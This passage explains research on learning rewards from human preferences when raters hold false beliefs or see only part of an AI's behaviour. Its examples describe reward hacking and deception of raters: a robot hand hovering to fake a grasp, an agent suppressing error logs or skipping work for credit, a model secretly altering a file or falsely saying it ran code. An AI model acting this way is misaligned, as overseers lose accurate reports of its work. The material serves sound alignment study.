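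Suppose a learning program fits the regret formula to this rater's choices, using the true layout of the grid and assuming that the rater knows it too. Under that assumption, the only explanation for the rater sending the robot away from the treasure is that the rater values the left edge for its own sake.

In an example with invented numbers, the robot starts on square 2 of a row of seven squares, and the treasure is on square 7. The robot loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for reaching the treasure. The regret formula fits the mistaken rater's choice between these clips if the reward function also includes a one-off prize of 5 points on square 1. A robot trained on that reward function will go left to collect the prize before walking to the treasure, which takes seven steps instead of five.

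### Adding the forecast to the score

Marklund and Van Roy score each clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the rater's estimate of what will follow:

bootstrapped return = Σ r + V(last state)

V is the value the rater places on the state in which the clip ends, and it can be wrong. The difference between two clips' scores goes into the usual formula:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic([Σ₁ r + V(end of clip 1)] − [Σ₂ r + V(end of clip 2)])

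The table applies this to the row of squares. A rater who knows the layout expects 4 more points from square 1, while one who believes in the shortcut expects 9. Both expect 7 from square 4.

| Model of the rater | One step left | Two steps right | Chance of choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return, any beliefs | −1 | −2 | 73% |
| Bootstrapped return, correct beliefs | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 12% |
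| Bootstrapped return, believes in the shortcut | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 95% |

To learn from recorded choices, the program adjusts r and V together to minimise

loss = −Σ log P(chosen clip preferred to rejected clip)

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. On a small grid, r and V can be tables, with one reward for each combination of state and action and one value for each state. For larger problems, they can be neural networks.

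A single choice cannot show how much of a clip's appeal comes from r and how much from V, but comparing clips with the same ending isolates r. Suppose another clip shows the robot going right, back again and then left, reaching the left edge in three steps instead of one. Each rater values the left edge equally in both clips, so V cancels. Both raters score the direct route 2 points higher and choose it 88% of the time. Once such comparisons have established the penalty for each step, comparisons between clips with different endings reveal V.

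This approach needs far fewer estimates than GeReL, with one value per square instead of four sets of believed probabilities. But V doesn't show why the rater is mistaken. For example, it can show that a rater expects a lot from the left edge, but not that the rater believes there is a shortcut there.

### Why the false belief stays out of the reward

The paper's main result, the Alignment Theorem, rests on two axioms:

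1. Some reward function expresses the rater's preferences between complete, endless futures. The rater prefers the future with the higher average reward, and if the averages are equal, the one that gains more along the way.
2. The rater compares clips by imagining how each would continue. The rater has in mind one set of domain dynamics and one policy for the robot, and prefers clip 1 exactly when they would prefer the imagined future that begins with clip 1.

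If both axioms hold, some pair of r and V reproduces all of the rater's preferences between clips. In every such pair, r expresses the rater's real goal, however wrong the future the rater imagines is.

We can build such a pair from the real reward. The rewards in an endless future can add up to an infinite total, so we subtract from every step the average reward that the rater expects in the long run. The adjusted rewards in the imagined future then add up to a finite total, V, which depends only on where the clip ends. A false belief can change V and the average, but subtracting the same average from every step leaves the differences between rewards unchanged.

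Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it spends on a goal square and 0 elsewhere. One rater expects it to reach the goal and stay there, which gives an average of 1 point per step. Subtracting that average makes the goal worth 0 and every other square −1. Another rater thinks the robot will keep wandering off and spend only half its time there, which gives an average of 0.5. The goal is then worth +0.5 and every other square −0.5, so the goal is still worth 1 point more than any other square.

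These two raters disagree about the robot's policy, not the layout. The second axiom allows for both kinds of mistake, so the theorem covers false beliefs about what the robot can do and about what it will choose to do.

The other half of the proof shows that no wrong reward could fit equally well. Suppose two candidate rewards are scaled so that the best step is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. If they still differ, some step must be worth, say, 0.6 under the first and 0.5 under the second. A long clip that repeats this step can be compared with an equally long clip that ends in the same state but is made up of 55% best steps and 45% worst steps. The mixture averages 0.55 per step under both rewards, so the repeated step scores higher than the mixture under the first reward and lower under the second. The two rewards therefore cannot both match the rater's preferences.

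This argument uses clips of any length and any sequence of steps, including some that no robot could perform. This is less of a problem in practice because raters are inconsistent. If they choose one clip over its alternative 73% of the time and another 95% of the time, we can infer from the percentages how strongly they prefer each one, so short clips can be enough.

### When the future depends on the clip

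The second axiom includes a condition on the imagined future, called stationarity here. The rater must believe that the share of time the robot eventually spends in each state doesn't depend on how a clip ends. Under this condition, what happens in a clip can help or harm the robot only temporarily.

A rater who thinks a fall down the stairs will destroy the robot breaks this condition. The average reward the rater expects depends on whether the robot fell, so there is no single constant to subtract. If the rater cares about an endless future, the loss is infinite and no finite V can represent it. A rater who looks only a limited distance ahead would see a finite loss, which V could represent. Marklund and Van Roy also extend the theorem to raters who ignore the future, by adding a fictitious state with zero value that the robot enters when the clip ends.

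The unknown constant can also cause trouble in tasks that end. Knox and colleagues describe a robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. If the learned reward is 2 points too high everywhere, the robot instead gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. In an endless task the same error would be harmless, because it would raise every policy's average equally. A developer who uses the bootstrapped model for a task that ends would therefore need to treat "finished" as a state with its own learned reward, rather than assume its reward is zero.

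### Two simulated raters with one goal

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid. Two simulated raters wanted the robot to go to the top right corner and stay there. Both thought the robot would get closer to the goal on 90% of its steps and stay put on the other 10%. But one also thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so this rater placed a high value on all four corners.

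The raters compared short random walks that ended on different squares. The fit recovered the shared goal from either rater's choices, but reducing the error in the reward to 0.1 took about 15,000 comparisons, on a scale where the goal is worth 1 and every other square 0. That error is still half of what guessing zero everywhere would give, since only one of the 25 squares has a reward. It is also a lot of data for estimating 50 numbers, a reward and a value for each square. The backflips in the 2017 experiments took only about 900 comparisons.

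Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied the first rater's values by 2, 4 or 8. This is because, under the logistic formula, the rater will almost always choose a clip that ends somewhere that looks far better, whatever happened during the clip. The table shows how little a 1-point difference in reward then changes the choices. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed to measure a small reward gap with the same precision.

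| Lead in expected future | Chosen if rewards are equal | Chosen with 1 extra point of reward | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 1× |
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 2.4× |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 14× |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.99% | about 750× |

Comparing only clips that end in the same state keeps every comparison in the top row. When the researchers did this, learning sped up, most of all where the values were largest. The ordinary partial-return formula also works for these comparisons, because there is no difference in V to model. A developer could therefore remove many false forecasts from the data just by choosing which clips to pair.

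This works only if the rater's forecast depends on where the clip ends and not on what happened before. The simulated raters never changed their minds. About one random move in five ran the robot into a wall and left it where it was, yet the second rater kept believing it could pass through. A real person would probably have noticed the mistake after a few dozen clips.

Real raters also draw conclusions about a machine from what they see it do. Suppose two clips end with a robot back at its dock, but in one it knocked over a vase on the way. The rater may then expect it to break more things, and mark it down for that expected damage as well as for the vase. V can't account for this extra penalty, because both clips end in the same state. The fitted reward therefore penalizes breaking a vase more than the rater thinks it should. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling raters who update their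 beliefs as they watch, but leave this to future work.

### Which learner suits which rater

A developer does not know which formula raters follow, so the learning program may assume the wrong one. Marklund and Van Roy work through the combinations of the formula raters follow and the formula the program assumes. They assume unlimited data and, for raters who follow regret, that the program has the correct dynamics. The table shows whether the program learns the rater's real goal in each case.

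| How the rater chooses | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The last column does best because the bootstrapped model includes partial return as a special case, with V equal to zero everywhere. A program that assumes partial return always keeps V at zero, so it ignores where a clip ends. Suppose one clip earns 0 points and ends in a state the rater values at +1, while another earns 0.5 and ends in one valued at −1. The rater picks the first clip 82% of the time, and if this pair comes up often enough, the program will rank the first clip's action higher.

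A program that assumes raters judge by regret can fail even with a rater who ignores the future. For example, a robot might lose 0.1 points for staying in a good state, none for leaving it, and 1 point for any action in a bad state. A rater who judges clips by partial return slightly prefers those in which the robot leaves the good state. The program treats this preference as a judgment about the best decision, so the robot learns to leave and ends up in the bad state.

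None of the three programs recovers the goal when the rater follows regret and has false beliefs. Such a rater judges a decision by what they think it does, even if the clip shows something else. If the robot drives into the left wall and stays there, a rater who believes in the shortcut still considers the decision excellent. This mistake enters the score for the step itself, where V cannot absorb it, so all three programs learn to reward driving into the wall.

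### What real raters do

How much the theorem helps therefore depends on whether people judge decisions or outcomes. Marklund and Van Roy tested their method only on simulated raters. The delivery van experiment by Knox and colleagues offers some support for a value term. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects, with a correlation of at least 0.3. But that experiment cannot distinguish regret from bootstrapped return, because the van always moved as instructed and the participants had learned how the grid worked. Under those conditions, the two models give the same prediction for any two clips with the same starting point.

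In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) created a setting where the two models can disagree. They added tunnels to the grid that sent the van to a random other tunnel, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. They then tried to steer people towards one model or the other by changing the question. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to make people judge by regret, while "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make them count both the points earned and the place where the van ended up, much as in the bootstrapped model.

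Both questions moved people slightly towards the intended model, but neither shift was statistically significant. The second question also moved people towards regret, and this unintended shift was significant. With only ten people per condition, the experiment could have missed all but large effects. The participants had learned how the tunnels worked, so the experiment didn't test raters with false beliefs. A better test would be to teach half the raters a false rule about the tunnels and check whether the bootstrapped model recovers the same reward from both halves.

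### When the forecast ends up in the reward

A later paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), shows what can go wrong if a developer doesn't separate the two. There, raters choose by bootstrapped return, but the program assumes they choose by partial return. If each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together, the program learns V plus a constant as the reward. It then rewards the robot for being in a promising position, whether or not that position leads to success.

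Their example has three states. The robot spends most of its time in a common state worth 0 points, which it rarely manages to leave. When it does leave, it passes through a stepping stone worth −1 point to a goal with a large reward, then returns to the common state. Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and the robot has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step.

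Suppose the learned reward gives the stepping stone +1 instead of −1, because raters like to see the robot there. Going round earns about 0.21 learned points per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 1. The robot therefore stays there forever and loses 1 point per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result. The raters' beliefs in this example are all correct. If they were false, the robot could get stuck in a place that doesn't lead to the goal, such as the left edge of the treasure grid.

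Marklund and colleagues point to a similar failure in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often first ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then build up to longer periods. An AI that learned to value the first step for its own sake might keep asking the patient to resist for only a minute, because a cured patient would stop coming.

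They warn that perfectly separating the forecast from the reward may be too difficult, and prove that in their example even a small mixture of the two can lead to the worst policy. This makes the 15,000 comparisons more of a concern, because a developer who stops collecting data early may be left with a reward that still contains some of the forecast.

### Planning with the reward, or copying the choices

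Recovering the right reward helps only if a planner or learner then uses it with better information than the rater had. In the treasure grid, a planner that has the true layout, or a robot that practises on the real grid, will find that the left edge is a dead end and go right. If developers instead train a policy directly on the choices, they skip this step, and the policy can inherit the rater's false forecast. Dandekar and colleagues tried to limit the resulting harm with their bound. *SP3O* (2026), for example, presents a preference model between partial return and regret, because people may judge a clip by the value of its last state and action. But it trains without a reward model, so it produces no separate reward for a planner to use.

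Another option is to have raters compare whole runs instead of short clips, so they don't have to forecast what happens next. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with simulated preferences, partly because labels based on the partial return of short clips don't match human judgments. The disadvantage is that a preference between long runs gives little information about which steps deserved credit or blame.

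### Complete answers from a language model

Most language model training looks like this, since raters compare complete answers. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, treating each answer as a single step removes most of the difference between preference models. If nothing follows the answer, V is zero and the score is just the reward. A rater can still be wrong about what has already happened, such as whether the model ran its code. The bootstrapped model cannot correct this kind of mistake because it assumes that raters see the steps in a clip correctly.

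Often, though, the conversation continues after the answer. Suppose one answer is a short working script, and the other is an outline of an ambitious app with a promise to build it over the next few messages. The rater values the script at 3 points and the outline at 1, but expects another 4 from the finished app. The rater therefore favors the outline by 2 points and chooses it 88% of the time, even if the model could never build the app.

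The bootstrapped formula describes this choice well, but developers cannot use it to recover the goal from the choice. Each answer leaves the conversation in a different state, with its own V, so an outline worth 1 now and 4 later and an outline worth 5 now and nothing later fit the data equally well. To tell which is true, developers would have to show raters what happened in the following messages, or find different answers that lead to the same state.

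Raters may differ on which situations count as the same state. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) points out that people may keep track of a situation in their own way, and that a learning program would then have to work out what their states are. For example, a rater may think two differently worded answers that give the same date for a bridge leave the user in the same position.

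Coding agents are a clearer case. Two runs can end with identical files even if only one agent asked before deleting anything. The rater then expects the program to perform the same way later in both runs, so these predictions cancel out, leaving the rater's opinion of how each agent worked. But if the rater expects to use the agent again, the careless run may also lower their expectations of its future work, and those expectations do not cancel out.

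## Modelling what the rater thinks the AI did

The bootstrapped formula allows for raters' false beliefs about what happens after a clip, but it assumes that they correctly see what happens during it, which isn't always true. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that had to grasp an object, with people rating videos of its attempts. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so on video it seemed to be grasping the object when it was holding nothing.

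*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) argues that mistaken praise is still useful to a developer who knows what the raters believed. If raters praised a robot hand because they mistakenly thought it was holding a ball, their praise is evidence that they want the ball held, and the developer can train the robot to hold it.

### What the camera leaves out

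Neither account records what the raters thought the hand could do. But a flat video does not show how far the hand is from the ball, so the raters had to fill in the distance themselves. It is reasonable to infer that their beliefs about the hand's abilities helped them do so.

Suppose a rater thinks the hand grasps the ball 80% of the time when it gets that close on screen. A grasp and a near miss look identical, so the video doesn't change this estimate. If a grasp is worth 1 point and a miss 0, the rater values the clip at 0.8 points and prefers it to an obvious miss 69% of the time. A rater who thinks the hand succeeds 10% of the time prefers the clip to an obvious miss only 52% of the time.

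The 2025 paper *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* offers some support for this inference. It reports that people with high expectations of AI often assumed that even its wrong answers were accurate, and sometimes doubted their own judgment when they disagreed with it. Their trust seemed to come from beliefs about its strengths, such as never getting distracted. A more direct test would show the hovering clip to two groups, after telling one that the hand was skilled and the other that it was clumsy.

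Accurate beliefs would not have solved the whole problem. If holding and hovering look exactly alike, no rater can score one above the other, whatever they believe about the hand. Training then does not reward holding, which is harder, any more than hovering. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

### Ratings of what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training does when raters see only part of an AI's behaviour. They assume that a rater considers everything that could have produced the picture, and averages over the possibilities:

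believed return = Σ B(behaviour | what the rater saw) × return of that behaviour

B is the probability the rater gives to each possible behaviour. The difference between two believed returns then goes into the usual logistic formula. A standard learning program is designed as if raters saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns the believed return instead of the true one.

The main results hold for any B, however unreasonable. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues describe a perfectly rational rater, who works out B from how the world responds to actions and from a prior belief about which policy the AI follows. These two inputs make up most of a capability belief.

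### An agent that hides its errors

In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. Success earns 10 more points and failure loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves nothing in the log, though a successful one still appears. The rater dislikes the suppression, so a hidden failure loses 1 point more than an open one.

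If the log shows only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, which is worth 1 point, or hidden a failure, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. A rater who thinks these are equally likely values the log at −2. A failure shown in the log is worth −4. The rater therefore scores a hidden failure 2 points higher than a visible one, although it is actually 1 point worse.

The table gives each policy's average return in two cases. In the first, CUDA installs half the time and the rater is 50% sure that a silent log hides a failure. In the second, CUDA installs 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure of this.

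| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return, 50% case | Believed return, 50% case | True return, 10% case | Believed return, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent should try to install it and log any errors, but it learns in training to hide them. With these numbers, honest logging would look better only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a log with no errors was hiding a failure.

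When CUDA is unlikely to install successfully, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a suspicious rater who sees no CUDA output in the log would assume that the agent hid a failure. The agent therefore learns to try installing CUDA anyway and leave any errors in the log so that the rater can see them. It loses an average of 3.5 points by doing this.

Lang and colleagues treat the rater's suspicion as a given number, but it could come from the rater's belief about what the agent can do. Suppose a rater thinks the agent is as likely to stop as to try CUDA with errors hidden. If the rater expects half of all attempts to succeed, 100 runs would include 50 stops and 25 hidden failures, so a third of silent logs would hide a failure. If the rater expects 90% to succeed, there would be only 5 hidden failures, and 9% of silent logs would hide one. Overestimating the agent's skill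 makes the rater less suspicious, so the agent gains more by hiding errors.

Once the agent hides every failure, all its silent logs come from failures. A rater who realised this would value a silent log at −5 and prefer one that shows an error. The paper shows that if a rater knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, the return they believe the policy earns equals, on average, its true return. But the rater would have to keep up with every change in the policy during training.

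### Taking credit for doing nothing

Trust can also lead an agent to learn not to try. In another of the paper's examples, the agent can install NumPy, a mathematics library, and the standard log shows only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. Suppose success is worth 5 points, failure −1 and not trying 0. If half of all attempts succeed, trying is worth 2 points on average.

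A rater who is 90% sure that silence means success values a silent log at 4.5 points. The agent can get that log every time by doing nothing, while trying would sometimes produce a visible error, so it learns not to try. A rater who is only 10% sure values a silent log at 0.5 points. The agent then learns to print a long report that proves NumPy is installed. The rater dislikes reading it, which takes 1 point off each success and lowers the true average from 2 points to 1.5.

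Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy makes raters overestimate it more than they would the best policy, so that they believe its return is higher. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. They call it overjustification when a policy accepts a lower true return to make raters underestimate it less. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

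They prove that if what people see depends only on what happened, with no randomness, at least one of these must occur whenever training produces a policy that raters favour but that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not one they favour. The proof starts from

believed return − true return = average overestimate − average underestimate

The trained policy has a higher believed return and a lower true return than the best policy, so its left side is larger. Its right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

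The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect training, and it does not estimate how much damage to expect. It also covers direct methods that skip the reward model. Related failures have appeared in experiments with simulated raters. Lang and Forré cite one in which a language model appeared to have completed a checklist because it had altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge. A model that falsely writes "I ran the code" in an answer likewise exploits what the rater cannot see.

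### When the learning program knows the belief

Lang and colleagues also tested a learning program that knew the rater's B, using exact choice probabilities from a simulated rater. In four versions of the two installation examples, standard training never found the best policy. The program that knew B found it in three of the four, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

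Modelling the rater's beliefs failed in the version where CUDA installs half the time. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices depend only on the average value of the two cases. If the rater thinks they are equally likely, 10 points for each fits the choices as well as 0 points for a success without suppression and 20 for one with it. A program that chooses the second scoring will teach the agent to suppress errors, even though its model of the rater's beliefs is exact.

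### Beliefs about features

A person who watches a hand or reads a log does not assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, which are the general properties a rater cares about, such as whether the hand holds the ball. Each behaviour has true feature strengths, λ, and the rater forms believed strengths, ε, from what they see. With r for the value of each feature to the rater,

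true return = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …

rating = ε₁r₁ + ε₂r₂ + …

The same r appears in both lines, so a program given ε can work out r from the ratings, then apply it to λ. The same method also covers raters who see everything but misunderstand it, such as someone who reads all of the code and misses a security flaw.

Suppose a rater cares about whether the hand holds the ball, worth 3 points, and whether it moves smoothly, worth 1. The program knows the two features but not their values. The rater watches the hand hover smoothly in front of the ball and thinks it is holding it. The true strengths are (0, 1), the believed strengths are (1, 1), and the rating is 4. The program learns only that

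r₁ + r₂ = 4

Many goals fit this equation.

| Value of holding, value of smoothness | Predicted rating | Worth of a jerky grasp | Worth of smooth hovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 (correct) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5, −1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

A robot trained on the values in the middle row would prefer smooth hovering to a jerky grasp, although the rater wants the opposite. Another clip that seems to contain twice as much of both features would get a rating of 8, but this would not help determine the values, because 2r₁ + 2r₂ = 8 is equivalent to the equation we already have.

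Now suppose the rater also sees the hand hover jerkily, and again thinks it is holding the ball. The believed strengths are (1, 0) and the rating is 3. The equations are now

r₁ + r₂ = 4

r₁ = 3

so r₂ must be 1. The rater misread both clips and never saw a real grasp, yet the program recovers the goal exactly. It can then work out that smooth hovering is worth 1 point and a smooth grasp is worth 4. A standard program, which assumes that the rater saw the hand hovering, would instead credit hovering with the 3 points meant for holding the ball.

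### Which part of the goal stays open

To state this generally, put the believed strengths into a matrix E, with one row for each clip and one column for each feature. The ratings are then E × r. If some change d to the feature values satisfies

E × d = 0

then r and r + d predict identical ratings. With only the smooth clip, d can be any multiple of (1, −1), because whatever holding gains, smoothness loses. Such a change alters the true return of a behaviour by λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + …, and Lang and Forré call the set of all these possible changes in return the ambiguity.

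Some returns can be certain even when the feature values are uncertain. For example, a smooth grasp has true strengths (1, 1), and every row of the table gives it 4 points. If no possible d changes the return of any behaviour, the ambiguity is zero and the belief model is "complete".

A model is complete if the true strengths of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of believed strengths. For example, smooth hovering is (0, 1), which equals (1, 1) − (1, 0), so its true return is the first rating minus the second, 4 − 3 = 1. A model can be complete even if the clips mislead the rater, as long as the resulting beliefs vary enough.

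If a rater never notices a feature, their ratings can't determine how much they value it. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates four pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one. A goal that rewards security flaws fits those ratings perfectly. Adding another piece of code in which the person does notice a flaw solves the problem, even though they still miss the original flaw.

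Prior knowledge can replace some ratings. In another example, a child's ratings of four stories reveal how much the child values four features, including scariness and moral lessons. Three stories are enough if we assume beforehand that the child likes scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, but this works only if the assumption is true.

Most RLHF uses comparisons rather than numerical ratings, which makes the requirements stricter. The two hovering clips both seem to show the hand holding the ball, so the value of holding cancels out when a rater compares them. We can learn only that smoothness is worth 1 point. To learn the value of holding, we would also have to show the rater a clip in which the hand is clearly not holding the ball.

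### If the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

In the hovering example, the program had an exact description of the rater's beliefs, which no developer would have. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only limited errors in the inferred goal. But the limit is looser when the ratings barely distinguish one goal from another.

If the program assumes the rater was 95% sure that the jerky hand held the ball, when the rater was certain, it estimates that holding is worth 3.16 points and smoothness 0.84, which is close to correct. But if the jerky clip is replaced by one that is 90% as smooth as the other and gets a rating of 3.9, the same error of 5 percentage points produces estimates of 6 points for holding and −2 for smoothness, as if the rater disliked smooth movement. Developers should therefore choose clips that give raters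 clearly different impressions.

### Covering the rater's real beliefs

A developer also doesn't know which features a rater uses. Lang and Forré suggest using a belief model that covers the rater's real one, meaning that it can reproduce both the ratings and the true returns for any goal the rater could have. If the model is also complete, any feature values that fit the ratings give the correct returns, even if the features are not the rater's own.

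For example, a program might distinguish between holding the ball with the fingertips and holding it in the palm, while the rater thinks only about holding. The program can express the rater's goal by giving both grips the same value. Adding the strengths of the two grip features translates them into the rater's single feature, holding. Lang and Forré prove that a linear translation like this is enough for covering, as long as it works for both the true strengths and the believed ones.

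A more detailed model may need more ratings, though. If every clip seems to show a fingertip grip, the program can't learn the value of a palm grip from the ratings. Using the rater's own model would avoid this problem, because the two grips are the same feature in that model.

### Borrowing features from a foundation model

Lang and Forré propose getting these features from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. When it reads text or watches a video, it produces internal activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent what it has recognised. Researchers have used tools called sparse autoencoders to translate activations into concepts people can understand, which suggests that a linear translation into a rater's features might exist. The proposal has four steps:

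1. Give the model what the rater saw, in a way that makes it understand the scene as the rater would, and record its activations.
2. Find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sums match the raters' feedback.
3. Give the model the full behaviour, without imitating the rater, and apply the same weights to its activations.
4. Train the AI on the resulting scores.

The first step is the most speculative. For cases where raters understand what they see but lack some information, Lang and Forré suggest giving the model the same incomplete view. This would be close to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model would be given only what raters saw while it learned from their choices, and the full behaviour afterwards.

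That approach may not correct a false capability belief, because the foundation model would fill in the missing information using its own expectations of the robot, which could differ from the rater's. Suppose the rater is certain that the hovering hand holds the ball, but the model's activations represent that feature at a strength of only 0.25. To match ratings of 4 for the smooth clip and 3 for the jerky one, the program must assign 12 points to holding instead of 3, and still only 1 to smoothness. The robot would then put far too little weight on moving smoothly.

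If raters misunderstand what they see, the developer could instead prompt or fine-tune the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré acknowledge that a prompt might change the model's answers without changing its activations. Models sometimes assert a statement while representing internally that it is false. An earlier version might also miss different things than people do.

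The model in the third step must recognise everything the rater cares about, including things the rater cannot check. Lang and Forré give the example of whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, which they expected only a vastly superhuman model to determine. The answer must also appear in the model's activations in a form that a linear translation can extract.

### Experiments still to run

Lang and Forré did not test their proposal. They suggest starting with simulated raters, whose features and beliefs researchers know, in small environments where researchers can calculate the ambiguity and predict when the method should fail. Researchers could then vary how much the raters see and compare the results with standard RLHF. They could also test the first step separately by using sparse autoencoders to check whether a model that imitates a rater stops representing the features the rater misses.

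*What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) studies a related problem. An agent learns a card-sorting rule from a human teacher and looks for signs that the teacher is wrong about what the agent knows. If it finds any, it tells the teacher what it still considers possible. Otherwise, it leaves this out to avoid burdening them. The agent has to model the teacher's beliefs about it, but it uses the model to correct those beliefs rather than to reinterpret ratings.

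Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, instead study a program that cannot fully observe its surroundings and must estimate what is happening. They prove a limit on the error in the reward it learns from people's comparisons. More comparisons reduce the error due to chance, but not the error due to the program's faulty model of the world. The beliefs in their analysis are the program's, so the results do not show how accurately a developer could model a rater's beliefs.

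## When goals and beliefs cannot be told apart

Lang and Forré's proposal requires a description of what raters believed. If a developer has to infer those beliefs from the same ratings as the goals, several combinations of goal and belief may explain the ratings equally well, and some of them call for opposite behaviour. The coffee robot's umbrella is a simple example.

### Two explanations for one rating

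How much a rater likes to see the robot use an umbrella in the rain depends on three numbers:

liking = dislike of a wet robot − believed risk of a spill × dislike of a spill

Suppose the rating shows a liking of 2 points. A confident rater, who thinks the umbrella causes a spill 10% of the time, would give this rating if they minded a wet robot by 3 points and a spill by 10, since 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 2. A doubtful rater, who minds a spill just as much but puts the risk at 40%, would give the same rating if they minded a wet robot by 6 points, since 6 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

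The difference matters as soon as the robot acts on the rating. If the real risk is 40%, the umbrella is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to the confident rater and 2 to the doubtful one, so the robot should leave it behind for the confident rater and take it for the doubtful one. A developer could not work out which rater gave the ratings, even with a thousand more ratings of umbrellas in the rain.

| Question | Confident rater | Doubtful rater |
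|---|---|---|
| Umbrella in the rain | 3 − 1 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Umbrella in the sun | −1 | −4 |
| Wet robot with a full cup, or dry robot with half the coffee spilled | −3 or −5 | −6 or −5 |

Asking about an umbrella in the sun, when it keeps nothing dry, distinguishes these two raters. But from the score we learn only the product of how likely a rater thinks a spill is and how much they dislike spills. A score of −1 fits a rater who expects spills 10% of the time and takes off 10 points for each one, but it also fits a rater who expects them 50% of the time and takes off 2.

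The question in the last row is only about outcomes, so the rater doesn't need to guess how the robot would reach them. Beliefs about the robot's skill therefore don't affect the answer, much as when two clips end in the same state. If losing half the coffee is half as bad as losing all of it, the confident rater picks the wet robot 88% of the time and the doubtful rater picks it 27% of the time. Together with the two umbrella scores, these percentages determine all three numbers. The question should say that the robot is wet but undamaged, in case the rater thinks water ruins robots.

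### The same goal with two beliefs

The coffee robot study could not show how much beliefs alone change ratings, because the robots' appearance changed people's goals too. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tried to change only the belief. They asked 211 people, mostly students, to help plan routes for Elfie, an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. A randomly chosen half read that the ground was stable, and the rest read that it was slippery near the edges. Participants never saw Elfie move, so they could not check what they had read.

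Participants chose between pairs of routes, dragged parts of a route to correct it, and placed obstacles to interrupt a route they disliked. The researchers measured whether each kind of feedback was closer to the best routes for slippery ground or for stable ground. Reading that the ground was stable moved the feedback towards the direct routes by about one standard deviation, and the researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds. Switching from comparisons to corrections would therefore not keep false beliefs out of the data.

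Participants also rated how likely Elfie was to slip. The change in these ratings accounted for a bit over half of the effect among people who had seen pictures of grass, and a third among people who had seen ice. The rest may be missing because one question is too crude to capture the whole belief. Or the text may have changed the goal a little, as the crash videos may have done, since one version began "BE CAREFUL!" and the other "Relax". It is hard to prove that the goal stayed fixed, even in a randomised trial designed to hold it fixed.

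### Any goal can fit

The umbrella formula assumes that raters weigh drawbacks against risks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we can infer from behaviour if we assume nothing about how a person reasons. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which includes every bias and false belief. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, which is all an observer sees.

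For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. To prove this, it is enough to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer can predict everything the person will do.

Take a rater who approves of umbrellas in the rain. Besides the sensible explanations, the following also fit:

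1. The rater wants nothing and approves of umbrellas automatically.
2. The rater values the act of approving umbrellas for its own sake, and always does whatever is most rewarding at that moment.
3. The rater hates approving umbrellas, and always does whatever they hate most.
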